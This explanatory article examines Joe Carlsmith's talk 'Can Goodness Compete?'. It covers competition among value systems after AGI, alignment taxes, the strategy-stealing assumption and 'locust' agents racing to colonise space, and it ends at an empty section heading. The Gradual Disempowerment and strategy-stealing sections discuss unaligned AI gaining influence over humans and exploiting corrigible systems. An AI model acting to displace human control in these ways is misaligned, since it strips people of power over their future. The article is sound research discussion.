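# Joe Carlsmith's "Can Goodness Compete?"

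## The talk and the question it asks

"Can Goodness Compete?" is a July 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about the distant future of a civilisation with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work humans can. Carlsmith asks whether agents with good values would lose power, over a long competition, to agents with other values, even if AI systems did what their owners wanted. He thinks they may well lose, especially to "locusts", his word for agents that want only to grow and consume. He concludes that the best futures would probably need limits on some forms of competition, though such limits also frighten him.

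### The occasion

Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and joined Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in 2018. His staff page just before the talk, Open Philanthropy's *Joe Carlsmith*, lists him as a senior research analyst working on risks from advanced AI. By that autumn his title was senior advisor. In November he left for the AI company Anthropic, to help write the constitution that describes the character and values the company wants its model Claude to have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith recalls joining and eventually leading a team that investigated and wrote down the beliefs about AI behind Open Philanthropy's spending. He had also written a long essay series, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, which explores how agents with different values should relate to one another, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*.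 The talk approaches the same subject through competition.

Carlsmith gave the talk twice. He first gave it as a keynote on 14 July at the Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshop, held in Vancouver alongside ICML, a major machine-learning conference. A 29-minute recording is available through *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, a recap by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the University of Toronto institute that supported the event. He gave a longer version at Mox in San Francisco, ending with audience questions. He posted the video and transcript of that version on 17 July, and the transcript is the fullest text of the argument.

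David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the workshop, according to the attendee's notes that Schaeffer (2025) published as *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. All four had co-written "Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper on how humans could gradually lose influence over their own institutions. According to the announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the purpose was to work out how to safeguard human interests once AI surpasses human abilities, and which good equilibria, if any, are stable. (An equilibrium here is a state of society that the forces acting on it tend to keep in place.) One of the listed questions was whether Malthusian conditions, in which populations grow until resources run short, must make it hard to preserve values that bring no competitive benefit. Carlsmith's keynote addresses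 that question almost directly.

Duvenaud wrote afterwards, in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which the world after AGI respects human interests. He did not think doom was obvious, but the best plan he knew of was still to ask AI what to do "and hope property rights hold". He worried that a workshop full of experts would give outsiders the impression that somebody was handling the problem. This is one organiser's opinion of a day that consisted mostly of talks under ten minutes long, and Duvenaud regretted not having pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses. Nobody seems to have settled the question since. The question of whether any equilibria preserve "non-competitive human values" appeared again in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement of the third workshop, for May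 2026.

### Power and goodness

The basic worry is that power wins competitions, and power is different from goodness. Whenever agents can give up some goodness for some power, those that do so gain on those that refuse. If the future holds a lot of competition, goodness loses, because the agents that refuse end up with little influence over the future.

Carlsmith uses the example of a company with a punishing work culture, which gives its staff only as much holiday as keeps them productive. If it could build digital workers that needed no holiday, it would give none. He fears that consciousness, joy and beauty are like holiday, in that they take up resources and a competitor that can do without them will. Power and goodness need not be opposed for this to happen, and they may go together much of the time. In a later podcast interview, Forethought's *Consciousness and competition*, Carlsmith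 said that if you optimise hard enough for one thing, by default you lose the other things that used to come with it.

People who think about the far future have long discussed this idea, and Carlsmith places his talk in that tradition. The economist Robin Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998) modelled a race to colonise space in which the colonists use up resources to stay ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) asked whether selection among future minds might remove everything we value in them. The blogger Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) collected cases in which competition forces everybody to sacrifice what they care about. Carlsmith also hears a version of the same worry in the remark that AI is really just capitalism.

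The workshop also heard a related but more concrete argument, about states. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, presented joint work with Allan Dafoe arguing that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well the society competes. Competition therefore selects among institutions, and a technology that looks harmless can lower welfare if it gives harsher institutions an advantage. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied with a game-theoretic model in which an equilibrium that maintains welfare exists if there are only two states. So even in the simple case, the conclusion depends on who is competing and how many competitors there are. Schaeffer could not tell whether MacInnes's talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong, and one could have the same doubt about "power wins" until its terms are defined.

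Carlsmith says little about what he means by goodness, and acknowledges this. He treats it as conceptually distinct from power, though the two could turn out to coincide in practice. He then lists things people fear losing, including consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering, and adequate reflection on what is good. The list does not need to be correct, because his argument works for any conception of the good that can diverge from power under pressure.

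Carlsmith declines to define competition. His examples are evolution, war, rivalry between firms and the spread of ideas, and he offers some features that they tend to share. Something searches over competitors or strategies, whether by deliberate planning or by variation and selection. Something is scarce. There are agents on both sides, so two rocks that collide are not competing even if the bigger one survives. The result is not mere luck, which rules out the children's card game War, where no player is better than any other. He is most interested in cases where each win makes the next one easier, because a small advantage then grows into a large one. In such cases, a narrow loss for goodness can be more than a setback, because repeated contests can permanently settle who runs things.

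In the question session at Mox, Carlsmith denied that competitiveness is a single scale with the strongest agent at the top, though "power wins" can make it sound like one. A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, and a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Power in the argument therefore has to mean whatever wins under the conditions that arise, and nobody knows what those will be.

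The talk is about the very long term, and Carlsmith says that what happens in the next hundred years is "up for grabs". He assumes that a good future needs agents who aim at good things and have a decent share of power, because in the long run goodness has to come from somebody trying to bring it about. He admits that this is not obvious, since the future might still be worth having if good agents lost but fierce competition happened to produce a great deal of joy as a by-product. He takes up that possibility near the end of the talk.

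### Whether humans can compete

Before he reaches the problem he cares about most, Carlsmith deals with two that he considers less fundamental. One is whether humans can compete. He thinks they can't compete in labour, because at the limits of technology biological humans are very unlikely to be the most efficient providers of almost any kind of work. The common reply that everybody will still want a human priest or poet assumes that "everybody" is human and still has money to spend. Carlsmith had softened slightly by the later interview, where he said a conversation with an economist had made his view of human jobs in an automated economy "more complicated", but he still expected the share of human labour to fall unless something seriously restricted competition. Anyone who wants human work to stay important in the long run would have to impose such restrictions, and Carlsmith does not think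 this is the right course.

Human values need not lose just because human workers do. Carlsmith illustrates this with a parent who hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard does the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are what is valued. In ordinary working life, one person often does the work, decides what to work for, and benefits from it. But these roles can be held by different people, so a parent who can't fight can still have well-protected children.

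AI could separate them on a much larger scale. Carlsmith describes a picture in which each person has an AI assistant that is as competitive as any other agent in the world. It makes money, fights its owner's wars and brings back resources for the owner to spend elsewhere on whatever they think worthwhile. AIs do all the labour in service of human values. Carlsmith finds this picture alien and says it depends on many questionable assumptions, including that a person's values can be separated from the person and given to a machine to pursue. He uses it anyway to isolate the question of whether good values could compete if the arrangement worked.

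The arrangement also requires the owners to keep their property. An audience member at Mox suggested that competition might reward goodness, since firms in a market compete to give people what they want, and AI will spread through markets. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to demand in proportion to the wealth behind it. Two unconscious agents, one devoted to making staples and the other to making paperclips, could trade and build factories for each other. The market would be working as markets normally do, but nothing in it would benefit a conscious being. Whether markets serve human preferences after AGI therefore depends on whether humans, or agents acting for them, still have something to spend. Duvenaud's line about property rights is thus less flippant than it sounds, because once wages are gone, people's property is most of what they have to bargain with.

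### Two kinds of alignment tax

Carlsmith also sets aside the problem of technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He treats it as one way for goodness to be uncompetitive. AI might be hard to aim at anything at all, or goodness might be an unusually hard target because it is hard to measure, so that a developer who is content to maximise clicks gets a working product sooner than one who wants users to be better off. Either way, whoever insists on good goals is at a disadvantage, usually called an alignment tax. In Schaeffer's notes on the keynote, this tax is slower and more expensive development and deployment.

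Carlsmith adds a second tax, which comes from the content of the values themselves. His example is a deontological constraint, meaning a rule against certain acts, such as lying or stealing, that holds even when breaking it would be advantageous. Suppose two companies have AI systems that follow instructions perfectly, but one owner forbids deception and the other does not care. Neither company bears the first tax, yet the first company still loses any contract it could win only by lying. It may recover some of this loss through a reputation for honesty, depending on its market. Alignment research can eliminate the first tax, but it does not reduce the second.

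This is how Carlsmith explains the unease many people felt on reading the organisers' paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any sudden takeover or coordinated betrayal by AI. On its account, economies, states and cultures have served human interests reasonably well because they could not run without human participation. As machines become the more competitive choice for labour, decisions, art and even companionship, that dependence disappears, along with the pressure to look after people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say. People also can't easily use one institution to defend their place in another, because companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which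 brings them more profit. By October 2026 the scenario had reached mainstream news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

Readers of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues tend to feel that part of what it describes would still be frightening even if alignment were, in some sense, solved. Carlsmith thinks the clearest way to state this fear is that other taxes and competitive pressures still apply once the traditional alignment tax is gone. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a pressure when they write that decision-makers will be pushed to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". A manager who keeps people on because their livelihoods matter faces a tax that comes from the content of that value, and even a perfectly obedient AI would not remove it.

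Carlsmith's framing fits other parts of the paper less well. When a state no longer needs its citizens' taxes, they lose the leverage that gave them influence over it, and this could happen even if caring about them cost the state almost nothing. This loss belongs with human labour becoming uncompetitive, which Carlsmith had already conceded. His worry is narrower than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because he focuses on what would remain a problem even if humans kept both their property and perfectly obedient machines.

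## A rival with different goals

Carlsmith's central test case is a contest between a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, and a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a powerful agent with a worthless goal. Both want all the matter and energy they can get. The utilitarian could do badly because fighting is wasteful, or because caring about happiness puts it at a disadvantage. Carlsmith thinks people too often conflate these worries, although preventing the waste may not remove the disadvantage.

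### Races that nobody wants to run

An arms race shows how competition can waste resources. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources, and whichever side has more weapons can conquer the other. If each spends 10 on weapons, they are evenly matched and each has 90 left. If each spends 60, they are still evenly matched, but each has only 40 left. Neither can safely cut back alone, so they may stay at 60 even though both would prefer 10. Carlsmith calls such cases negative-sum dynamics, meaning competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative.

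The paperclip maximizer has as much reason as the utilitarian to want this to stop, because metal used for missiles can't be used for paperclips. So the two can bargain, and if they foresee the waste and can make commitments that each trusts the other to keep, both can go down to 10. Carlsmith admits that this is easier said than done, but he hopes that better technology will make agents much better at coordinating, and it helps that neither side wants the waste. He was more guarded in the shorter keynote, if Schaeffer's notes are right in describing the chances of such coordination as "not at all clear". A side that secretly kept its 60 would win the war, so the two need a way to check on each other as well as a deal that both like.

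Even when coordination works and nobody wastes anything, the utilitarian may still lose ground if the paperclip maximizer can do something profitable that the utilitarian can't or won't do. The rival has no reason to give up that advantage without getting something in return. The utilitarian could perhaps give it resources in exchange for stopping, but losing those resources would also put the utilitarian at a disadvantage. Carlsmith complains that "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander's essay on competition, does not adequately separate these cases from the ones in which everybody loses. Readers who miss the distinction will expect a good enough treaty to fix any harmful competition.

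### Copying the paperclip maximizer

The utilitarian may not have any such handicap, because until the very end it can do everything the paperclip maximizer does. It can build the same mines and factories, fight the same wars and sign the same treaties. The two differ only once they have the resources, when one makes paperclips and the other makes happy minds.

The idea that good agents can copy in this way is called the strategy-stealing assumption. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and humans control 99%. (Carlsmith dates the essay to 2021, but Christiano posted it in September 2019.) Humans could hope to end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. They will if, for any strategy the AI could use, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar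 amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, which matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, one can prove that the second player has no winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move, which never hurts, and then steal that strategy and win too. The players can't both win, so no such strategy exists. Christiano uses the phrase much more loosely, because the future is not a board game with equal players, and he grants that it only roughly resembles one.

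Jessica Taylor had already made the underlying argument in a 2017 post, *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, though Taylor later thought the idea had come from Christiano. In a unit-sum game, players divide a fixed total. The game is symmetric if no player has a built-in advantage, so that swapping two players' moves swaps their winnings. Taylor considers a coalition of (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. Christiano's case is k = 100. The 99% can split into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's 1%, and each group can play as the AI plays. There are then 100 identical groups, so by symmetry each can expect 1% of the total, and the humans together can expect 99%.

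The symmetry argument protects only majorities, so good agents who start out as a minority get no guarantee from it. Taylor shows why with a game in which n players each pick one of k options, and those who picked the most popular option share the prize equally. A coalition with more than half the players can secretly agree on a random option, which is then certain to be the most popular. An outsider guesses it with probability 1/k, and even then gets at most 2/n of the prize, because more than n/2 players are sharing it. There are at most n/2 outsiders, so together they can expect at most 1/k of the prize. With a hundred options, a minority of 49% can expect no more than 1% of the prize, whatever strategy it uses.

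The majority also has to be organised. In a game with five players, each chooses red or blue, and then everyone in the larger group pays a dollar to everyone in the smaller one. Two friends who agree to choose different colours always profit. If the split is three to two, one friend collects three dollars and the other pays two. A lone player can't copy this strategy, but another pair can. Each pair then makes a dollar, and the fifth player loses two. Christiano's phrase about a group "of similar size" has a similar unstated requirement. Humans who own 99% of the world but act separately may be unable to copy an AI whose many instances act as one.

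In Christiano's own counterexample, an AI invests everything it has in the long-run future, while humans invest a tenth of their resources and spend the rest on other things they care about. If the AI starts with 1 unit and humans with 99, the AI invests 1 unit and humans invest 9.9, so the AI's share of future influence is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, instead of 1%. Christiano responds by counting only the part of human preferences that concerns the long term. The AI then gets a one-time advantage, but the humans who care about the future can go on copying its strategy as before.

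Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, found this "too glib". If people would wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the long term, then a one-time loss could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value. The loss may also happen more than once. If humans spend nine-tenths of their holdings a second time, while both sides' investments otherwise grow at the same rate, the AI's share rises to about 50%. After a third time, it rises to about 91%. Christiano's answer therefore works only if people set some wealth aside for the future and don't spend it.

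Dai's deeper objection was that people may not understand a rival's strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano hopes for AI that is corrigible, meaning roughly that it leaves its user in control and able to correct it. Dai argued that such an AI would also respect its user's mistakes, which unaligned AIs could exploit. Christiano replied that the user need not choose the strategy. The user could give the AI an instruction as broad as making money and leaving the user in control of that money, and the AI would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources are useful. This seems a fair reply for a user who is willing to delegate nearly everything, but less so for one who wants to understand the plan before approving it. Dai and Christiano disagreed about how much a corrigible AI could do without its user's understanding.

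In the same exchange, Christiano added a failure that he thought probably belonged in the essay, which is that even if somebody solves alignment, people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Overall, he thought the strategy-stealing assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation to reason with. Carlsmith is more doubtful, and most of his reasons concern things that good agents would refuse to copy.

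### Where copying fails

Moral constraints are the clearest example. The company loses contracts because its owner forbids deception, while the paperclip maximizer will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goal. A reputation for honesty gives little advantage over a rival that lies only when it can get away with it. Carlsmith notes that much fiction is about this kind of contest, and that goodness somehow wins anyway.

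A strategy can also be bad without breaking any rule. Suppose the most productive digital workers are ones that suffer. A utilitarian has no rule against using them, but their suffering lowers the total welfare that the utilitarian is trying to raise. The paperclip maximizer doesn't have this problem, since suffering doesn't affect the number of paperclips. The utilitarian could copy the strategy and hope to make up for the suffering later with the resources it wins. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much suffering the contest requires and how long it lasts. If the contest never ends, the utilitarian never gets to do the good that was meant to make up for the suffering. The same asymmetry applies to strategies that only risk causing harm.

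Good agents may also have more to protect. If they care about biological humans, they must defend bodies that need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. A rival made only of machines could release a pathogen against those humans, and the defenders couldn't use the same weapon in return because a pathogen can't infect machines.

Preventing value drift, the gradual change of goals over time or from one generation to the next, also takes resources. An agent that makes a thousand copies of itself, and cares what they will value, must check them and perhaps slow down. Carlsmith imagines an agent that doesn't mind what its successors value, and so avoids this work. The paperclip maximizer is not such an agent, because it wants paperclips in the far future and has as much reason as the utilitarian to keep its successors loyal. The advantage goes to agents that are only weakly attached to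 any particular goal, and their success would not ensure that any particular goal wins.

Some values may also be easier to talk people into than others. If agents can be argued out of kindness more easily than into it, kindness becomes less common even when both sides have equally skilled persuaders. Carlsmith offers no evidence about which values would benefit, and this difference could as easily help good values as hurt them.

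The last item on Carlsmith's list is lack of reflection. An agent whose strategy involves a great deal of suffering might be horrified if it thought about it, but it never does, and it gets ahead of agents that stop to think. In the question session, Carlsmith acknowledges that this is partly a problem of rationality, and that real agents don't divide neatly into values and the power to pursue them. It still belongs on the list if careful reflection is part of goodness, as he thinks it is.

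Christiano's essay lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, several of which are also on Carlsmith's list: value drift, human fragility, uneven persuasion and recklessness. Christiano begins with the difficulty of aligning AI, which Carlsmith sets aside. He also includes bargaining that depends on what the parties value. For example, a threat to create suffering gives leverage over somebody who cares about suffering, but not over a paperclip maximizer. Moral constraints and intrinsically bad strategies have a larger place in Carlsmith's list, because Christiano mostly asks whether humans could copy an unaligned AI, while Carlsmith also asks whether good agents could copy a ruthless one and still be good.

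### Harsh states

The history of states provides some evidence about whether bad strategies can be competitive. People often take comfort from the success of liberal societies over the past century. Carlsmith replies that a hundred years covers only a small sample of the possible political systems, and that others less compatible with our values might be more competitive.

MacInnes and Dafoe's argument about selection among institutions supplies a mechanism for this. According to Schaeffer's notes, MacInnes said in a talk that AI could lead to a bad future through "bad evolution", as distinct from bad technology or bad actors. People could end up miserable without anyone intending it. "Anarchy as Architect", a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, models this process. It charts possible societies by how well their people live and how well they compete. Technology determines which positions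 on the chart are possible, and competition then eliminates the societies that fall too far behind.

In an example with invented numbers, a free society has a competitiveness of 8, its strongest rival has 9, and a society survives if it is within 2 points of the leader. Then a new surveillance technology allows a police state to reach 12. The free society is as strong as before, and its people could otherwise go on living as they do, but the minimum for survival is now 10, so it must become harsher or disappear. If the technology had instead raised a free society to 12, the same pressure would have pushed other states towards freedom. In this model, whether competition favours freedom or cruelty depends on which kinds of society new technology strengthens.

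The free society could keep its territory by copying the police state's institutions, but its citizens would then live in a police state. A paperclip maximizer's rival can copy the maximizer's methods without adopting its goals, whereas here the methods are the harmful institutions themselves. A government could convince itself that it will restore freedom after winning, but with several strong rivals, it may never be safe to do so.

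Patell's two-state reply used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the more successful ones become more common. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* calls the reply a direct rebuttal. The Schwartz Reisman Institute says the result holds "under certain conditions" and gives the two-state case as an example. The public summaries do not include the payoffs or explain how the states' strategies change, so it is hard to judge how much the result depends on either. Patell lists a paper on the subject, "Cooperation as Bulwark", as work in progress.

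The result shows that competing states can treat their citizens well and remain in equilibrium. It doesn't show that they will reach that equilibrium or rule out a harsh one, so even at face value it doesn't refute MacInnes. MacInnes's conclusion also applied only to "sufficiently competitive conditions". The number of states may matter because it affects cooperation, which Patell's title mentions. If there are only two, each knows who broke an agreement and can respond, but among twenty, a harsh state can target its weakest neighbour while the others leave the response to somebody else.

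The dispute also depends on what the rulers want. If both governments would prefer to treat their citizens well, mutual harshness is another arms race, and cooperation is the right remedy. If one government doesn't care about its citizens, it loses nothing it values by being harsh, and the kinder government has to offer it some other reason to hold back. A proof that welfare survives among states that all want it to survive would not address Carlsmith's harder problem.

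### Choosing the rival

A reader might suspect that Carlsmith has set up all of these failures so that good values lose. An audience member at Mox pointed out that many of them could favour either side. A bad agent may have scruples of its own, or be unwilling to destroy something that a good agent would happily give up. Why should the failures favour bad values in general?

Carlsmith largely conceded the point. He called his way of arguing "a little cheat-sy", because he can search all possible value systems for a rival that beats good values. If moral constraints or the need to protect frail humans are a handicap, he can pick a rival without that handicap. It would be astonishing if no possible value system had any advantage over ours, so finding one that does is not much of an achievement. He took this as a reason for hope, since the rival that would win may never arise.

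How much hope the objection offers depends on how the rivals arise. If a few people design the major agents of the future, the dangerous combination may never come up. If agents vary a great deal and the winners multiply, even a rare combination could eventually take over, and the objection loses most of its force. Carlsmith also thinks some of the failures remain despite the objection. Moral constraints come up repeatedly, and if pursuing good ends requires ruthlessness, good agents have a problem against many different rivals, not just one he picked for the purpose.

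Another questioner found the strategy-stealing assumption "obviously crazy". An agent might want only to find a collision in a large hash function, meaning two inputs that give the same output. This can be extraordinarily hard, and the agent's best strategy would look nothing like anyone else's. Carlsmith answered that value systems are plainly not all equally competitive, and that the assumption does not require them to be. He said one should start with a best guess about one's own values and look for particular disadvantages. He added that the assumption unsurprisingly comes from a broadly consequentialist tradition, in which only an act's outcomes determine whether it is right. A consequentialist can treat the whole contest as preparation and judge it by how it ends. Someone who thinks it matters how one wins has, from the outset, much less reason to believe the assumption.

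A commenter on the transcript suggested that people disagree about the assumption because they use the word "values" for two different things. Paperclip maximizers and utilitarians have goals that need not involve their own survival, so they can change their methods freely and keep the goal. The values of animals and traditional cultures are more like strategies for surviving and spreading. A people with a weekly day of rest can't copy a neighbour that works all seven days without giving up the custom, even if they must copy it to survive. Much of what Carlsmith means by goodness, such as leisure and concern for the weak, seems to be at least partly of this second kind. The commenter tentatively put locusts in the same group, as agents whose way of surviving is also what they value.

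## A rival that wants only to expand

In the question session, Carlsmith said he worried most about locusts, which have no further purpose for the resources they consume. He imagines arriving in a new galaxy where burning everything would get you to the next galaxy 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would think this crazy, because the galaxy could have become paperclips, and a utilitarian would object for much the same reason. The locust would burn the galaxy and leave, so it would gain on both of them if speed decides who gets the next one.

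Bargaining with a locust doesn't help much, because it has no use for a galaxy it has saved. The utilitarian and the paperclip maximizer, by contrast, could agree not to burn galaxies. Carlsmith compares restraint towards a locust to cooperating with a program that defects whatever you do. Arms races are just as hard to stop, since locusts, as he puts it, "just love weapons".

His description covers two agents that can behave differently: an expander, which wants as much territory as possible and burns things only when that helps, and a burner, which wants the burning itself. An expander might leave some galaxies intact in exchange for territory, although the utilitarian would then have less. It is hard to think of anything a burner would accept in exchange except more to burn.

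An audience member asked whether locusts need to be intelligent, since a mindless blight might spread just as well. Carlsmith answered that an agent fighting clever rivals would probably have to become clever itself. He worries most about locusts backed by a superintelligence, because good agents then gain no advantage from having one too.

### Selection at the frontier

Locusts can appear without anyone designing them. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) described how a race for new territory could select for a locust's values. He wrote the paper partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In his model, "seeds" land at oases such as stars, grow colonies there and send out more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, the first seed to land keeps the oasis, and Hanson ignores differences in how hard oases are to defend. The colonists' values vary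 or mutate, each colony acts on its own values, and the process has gone on for a long time.

The colonists at the very front are then the ones with the highest average speed, counting the time they spend growing at each stop. Let R be the resources a colony has gathered (after the fixed cost of a launch site), C the cost of launching one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The colony's number of surviving offspring is

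G = R / (C × A).

At a stable front, G is 1. If it were higher, some colonies could pull ahead by leaving a little earlier or sending their seeds a little further, even with fewer surviving offspring, and their descendants would become the new front. Selection therefore favors giving up surplus offspring for speed until G falls to 1. Even if a colony launches a trillion seeds, on average only one founds a new colony.

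In this model, colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up and don't stay to build anything lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. This is less destructive than Carlsmith's picture, because the colonists ignore resources that would take too long to exploit. Hanson allows that a slower wave of colonists with different values could come through afterwards and use them. At 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume, since volume grows with the cube of distance. So good agents might live on what the locusts leave, at least if the locusts are expanders. Hanson lists these slower waves among the things his paper neglects, along with property rights and other kinds of coordination between colonies.

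Selection also needs many generations. Hanson's colonists make fairly short hops, so there are many of them. In *Space races* (2018), the futurist Anders Sandberg points out that if probes can fly directly between distant galaxies, there are few generations in which selection can change what the colonists want. Locusts would then be more likely to come from somebody's deliberate choice, or from competition before the launch.

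### Racing first and building later

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and the long-term future, described this contest in a 2012 blog post. Two advanced civilisations near each other start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can race at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start producing welfare. He was applying the strategy-stealing assumption to space several years before Christiano's essay.

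The Eudaimonians' probes must carry instructions for creating good lives later, which the Locusts' probes don't need. But any self-replicating probe already needs an AI, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to this. They could be as short as an order to obey messages travelling behind the frontier. Data also makes up little of a probe's mass compared with its engines, manufacturing equipment and shielding, so the extra instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts over 10 billion light years. Random differences in the distances between stars, or a few meteorite impacts, would have a far larger effect.

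The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race covers only some billions of light years and ends before this small penalty adds up. Without that limit, the Locusts would be a trillion light years ahead after a trillion trillion light years, and could close off the space in front of the Eudaimonians.

Shulman also expected the Eudaimonians to keep their values on the way. Animals mutate with each generation, but computers can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors. A probe with good error correction could copy itself many times and still carry out the original plan.

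Locusts left behind the frontier would burn whole galaxies for tiny gains. Shulman imagines them dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, just to send advice that makes the leading probes a trillionth faster for a while. The Eudaimonians would copy such projects early on if the boost were noticeable, since burning one galaxy near the start might win them many more. They would stop as the universe filled up and there was less left to win, and they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached.

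Hanson replied in the comments that this works for colonists who control a large share of the initial frontier and are patient enough to compete as hard as everybody else before settling down. He added that it takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This is a good answer if the makers of the probes can specify what they want and trust the copies to preserve it, but it helps less if they are under pressure to launch before they have worked that out. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk suggested that a race to launch probes could penalise people who want to reflect first.

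Shulman's figure of a trillionth covers the resources needed to carry good values on the probe. Matching a rival that burns galaxies could take far more, and the two sides could end up with equal territory after burning most of what they passed through. How much the Eudaimonians would have to burn depends on how much speed they would gain by burning it.

### What burning buys

Sandberg's report gives a simple way to calculate this. Suppose a civilisation makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. If its resources have total mass R, the available energy is (1 − f)Rc², where c is the speed of light. The probes have mass fR, and their kinetic energy is (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is the factor by which relativity slows a moving clock. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f, and the speed is then

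v = c√(1 − f²).

The table below shows what this means for a journey of a billion light years, ignoring cosmic expansion. The last column assumes the civilisation has enough matter to make 1,000 probes of a given mass if it burns none.

| Share burned | Speed | Arrival after a light signal | Probes launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.866c | 155 million years | 500 |
| 90% | 0.995c | 5 million years | 100 |
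| 99% | 0.99995c | 50,000 years | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.9999995c | 500 years | 1 |

A locust that burns 99% arrives about 5 million years before a rival that burns 90%, but with a tenth as many probes. Burning 99.9% would get it there less than 50,000 years sooner than burning 99%.

Five million years is a small part of such a journey, but a lead that long is enough to win the destination if the first to arrive can hold it. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate that settlers might need only about 40 years to put a new system's resources to use, so the locust would have had plenty of time to establish itself before the slower side arrived. The lead doesn't matter if the slower side set out more than 5 million years earlier, if the locust sent its few probes elsewhere or lost them on the way, or if later arrivals can take territory from earlier ones. Over the 2.5 million light years to the Andromeda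 galaxy, the same difference in speed gives a lead of only about 12,500 years.

The formula also overstates how well the locust would do. Burning 99% means a γ of 100, and at that speed even thin gas strikes the probe like a particle beam. Sandberg calculates that in the gas between the stars, a cubic probe one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, and a metre-long needle with a front of one square centimetre at about 96. The gas between galaxies is much thinner, so the limit there would be higher, but dust is also a danger. The probe also has to stop. With a perfect rocket, its starting mass must be about 20 times its payload at a γ of 10, and about 200 times at 100. Compared with burning 90%, burning 99% therefore means launching a tenth as many probes of the same mass, each delivering a tenth as much payload, unless they can brake with something like a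 magnetic sail.

If there is a practical top speed, both sides can reach it, and burning more resources won't put either ahead. Sandberg notes that a civilisation with resources to spare could still send more probes, as "lottery tickets" in case the others fail. Reaching high speeds takes little of the universe's matter. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), estimates that trillions of launches at 0.9c would take about 0.1% of the Sun's energy over a few thousand years. Probes at 0.9c could reach about 72% of the volume that light could, and probes at 0.99c about 97%. These percentages assume no competition, and a faster rival could still reach all of that territory first.

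The dispute has continued on the forums, where *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* argues that colonising space is closer to a tragedy of the commons than to a game with a fixed prize, because you can burn resources to grab a larger share. One commenter replied that this is possible but unlikely, partly because strongly locust-like values are not that likely. A participant then offered a toy model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to how much each has burned. If both care about what they keep, each burns a quarter of a galaxy and ends up with three-quarters. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy evenly and burn nothing, each would have had a whole one.

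The model has no locust, but it is easy to add one. A locust that cares only about winning the second galaxy burns its entire half of the first. The good agent does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29% of the second galaxy and leaves it with 0.59 of a galaxy in total. Matching the locust would win it half of the second galaxy but leave it with only 0.5 in total. The two players started out equal, but the locust enters the next contest with 0.71 of a galaxy to the good agent's 0.59. This result depends on the rule that burning more always wins more. If both players can reach top speed with a thousandth of a galaxy, most of the locust's extra burning is wasted.

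A locust can also burn its resources too early. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a target 200 light years away. One has most of the initial resources, leaves at once at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. The other could manage only 0.55c if it left at once, but it collects nearby resources first, then travels faster and arrives after 214 years. An intelligent expander would also gather resources first. A locust that burned everything as soon as it could would lose to both that expander and the Eudaimonians.

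### Whether territory can be held

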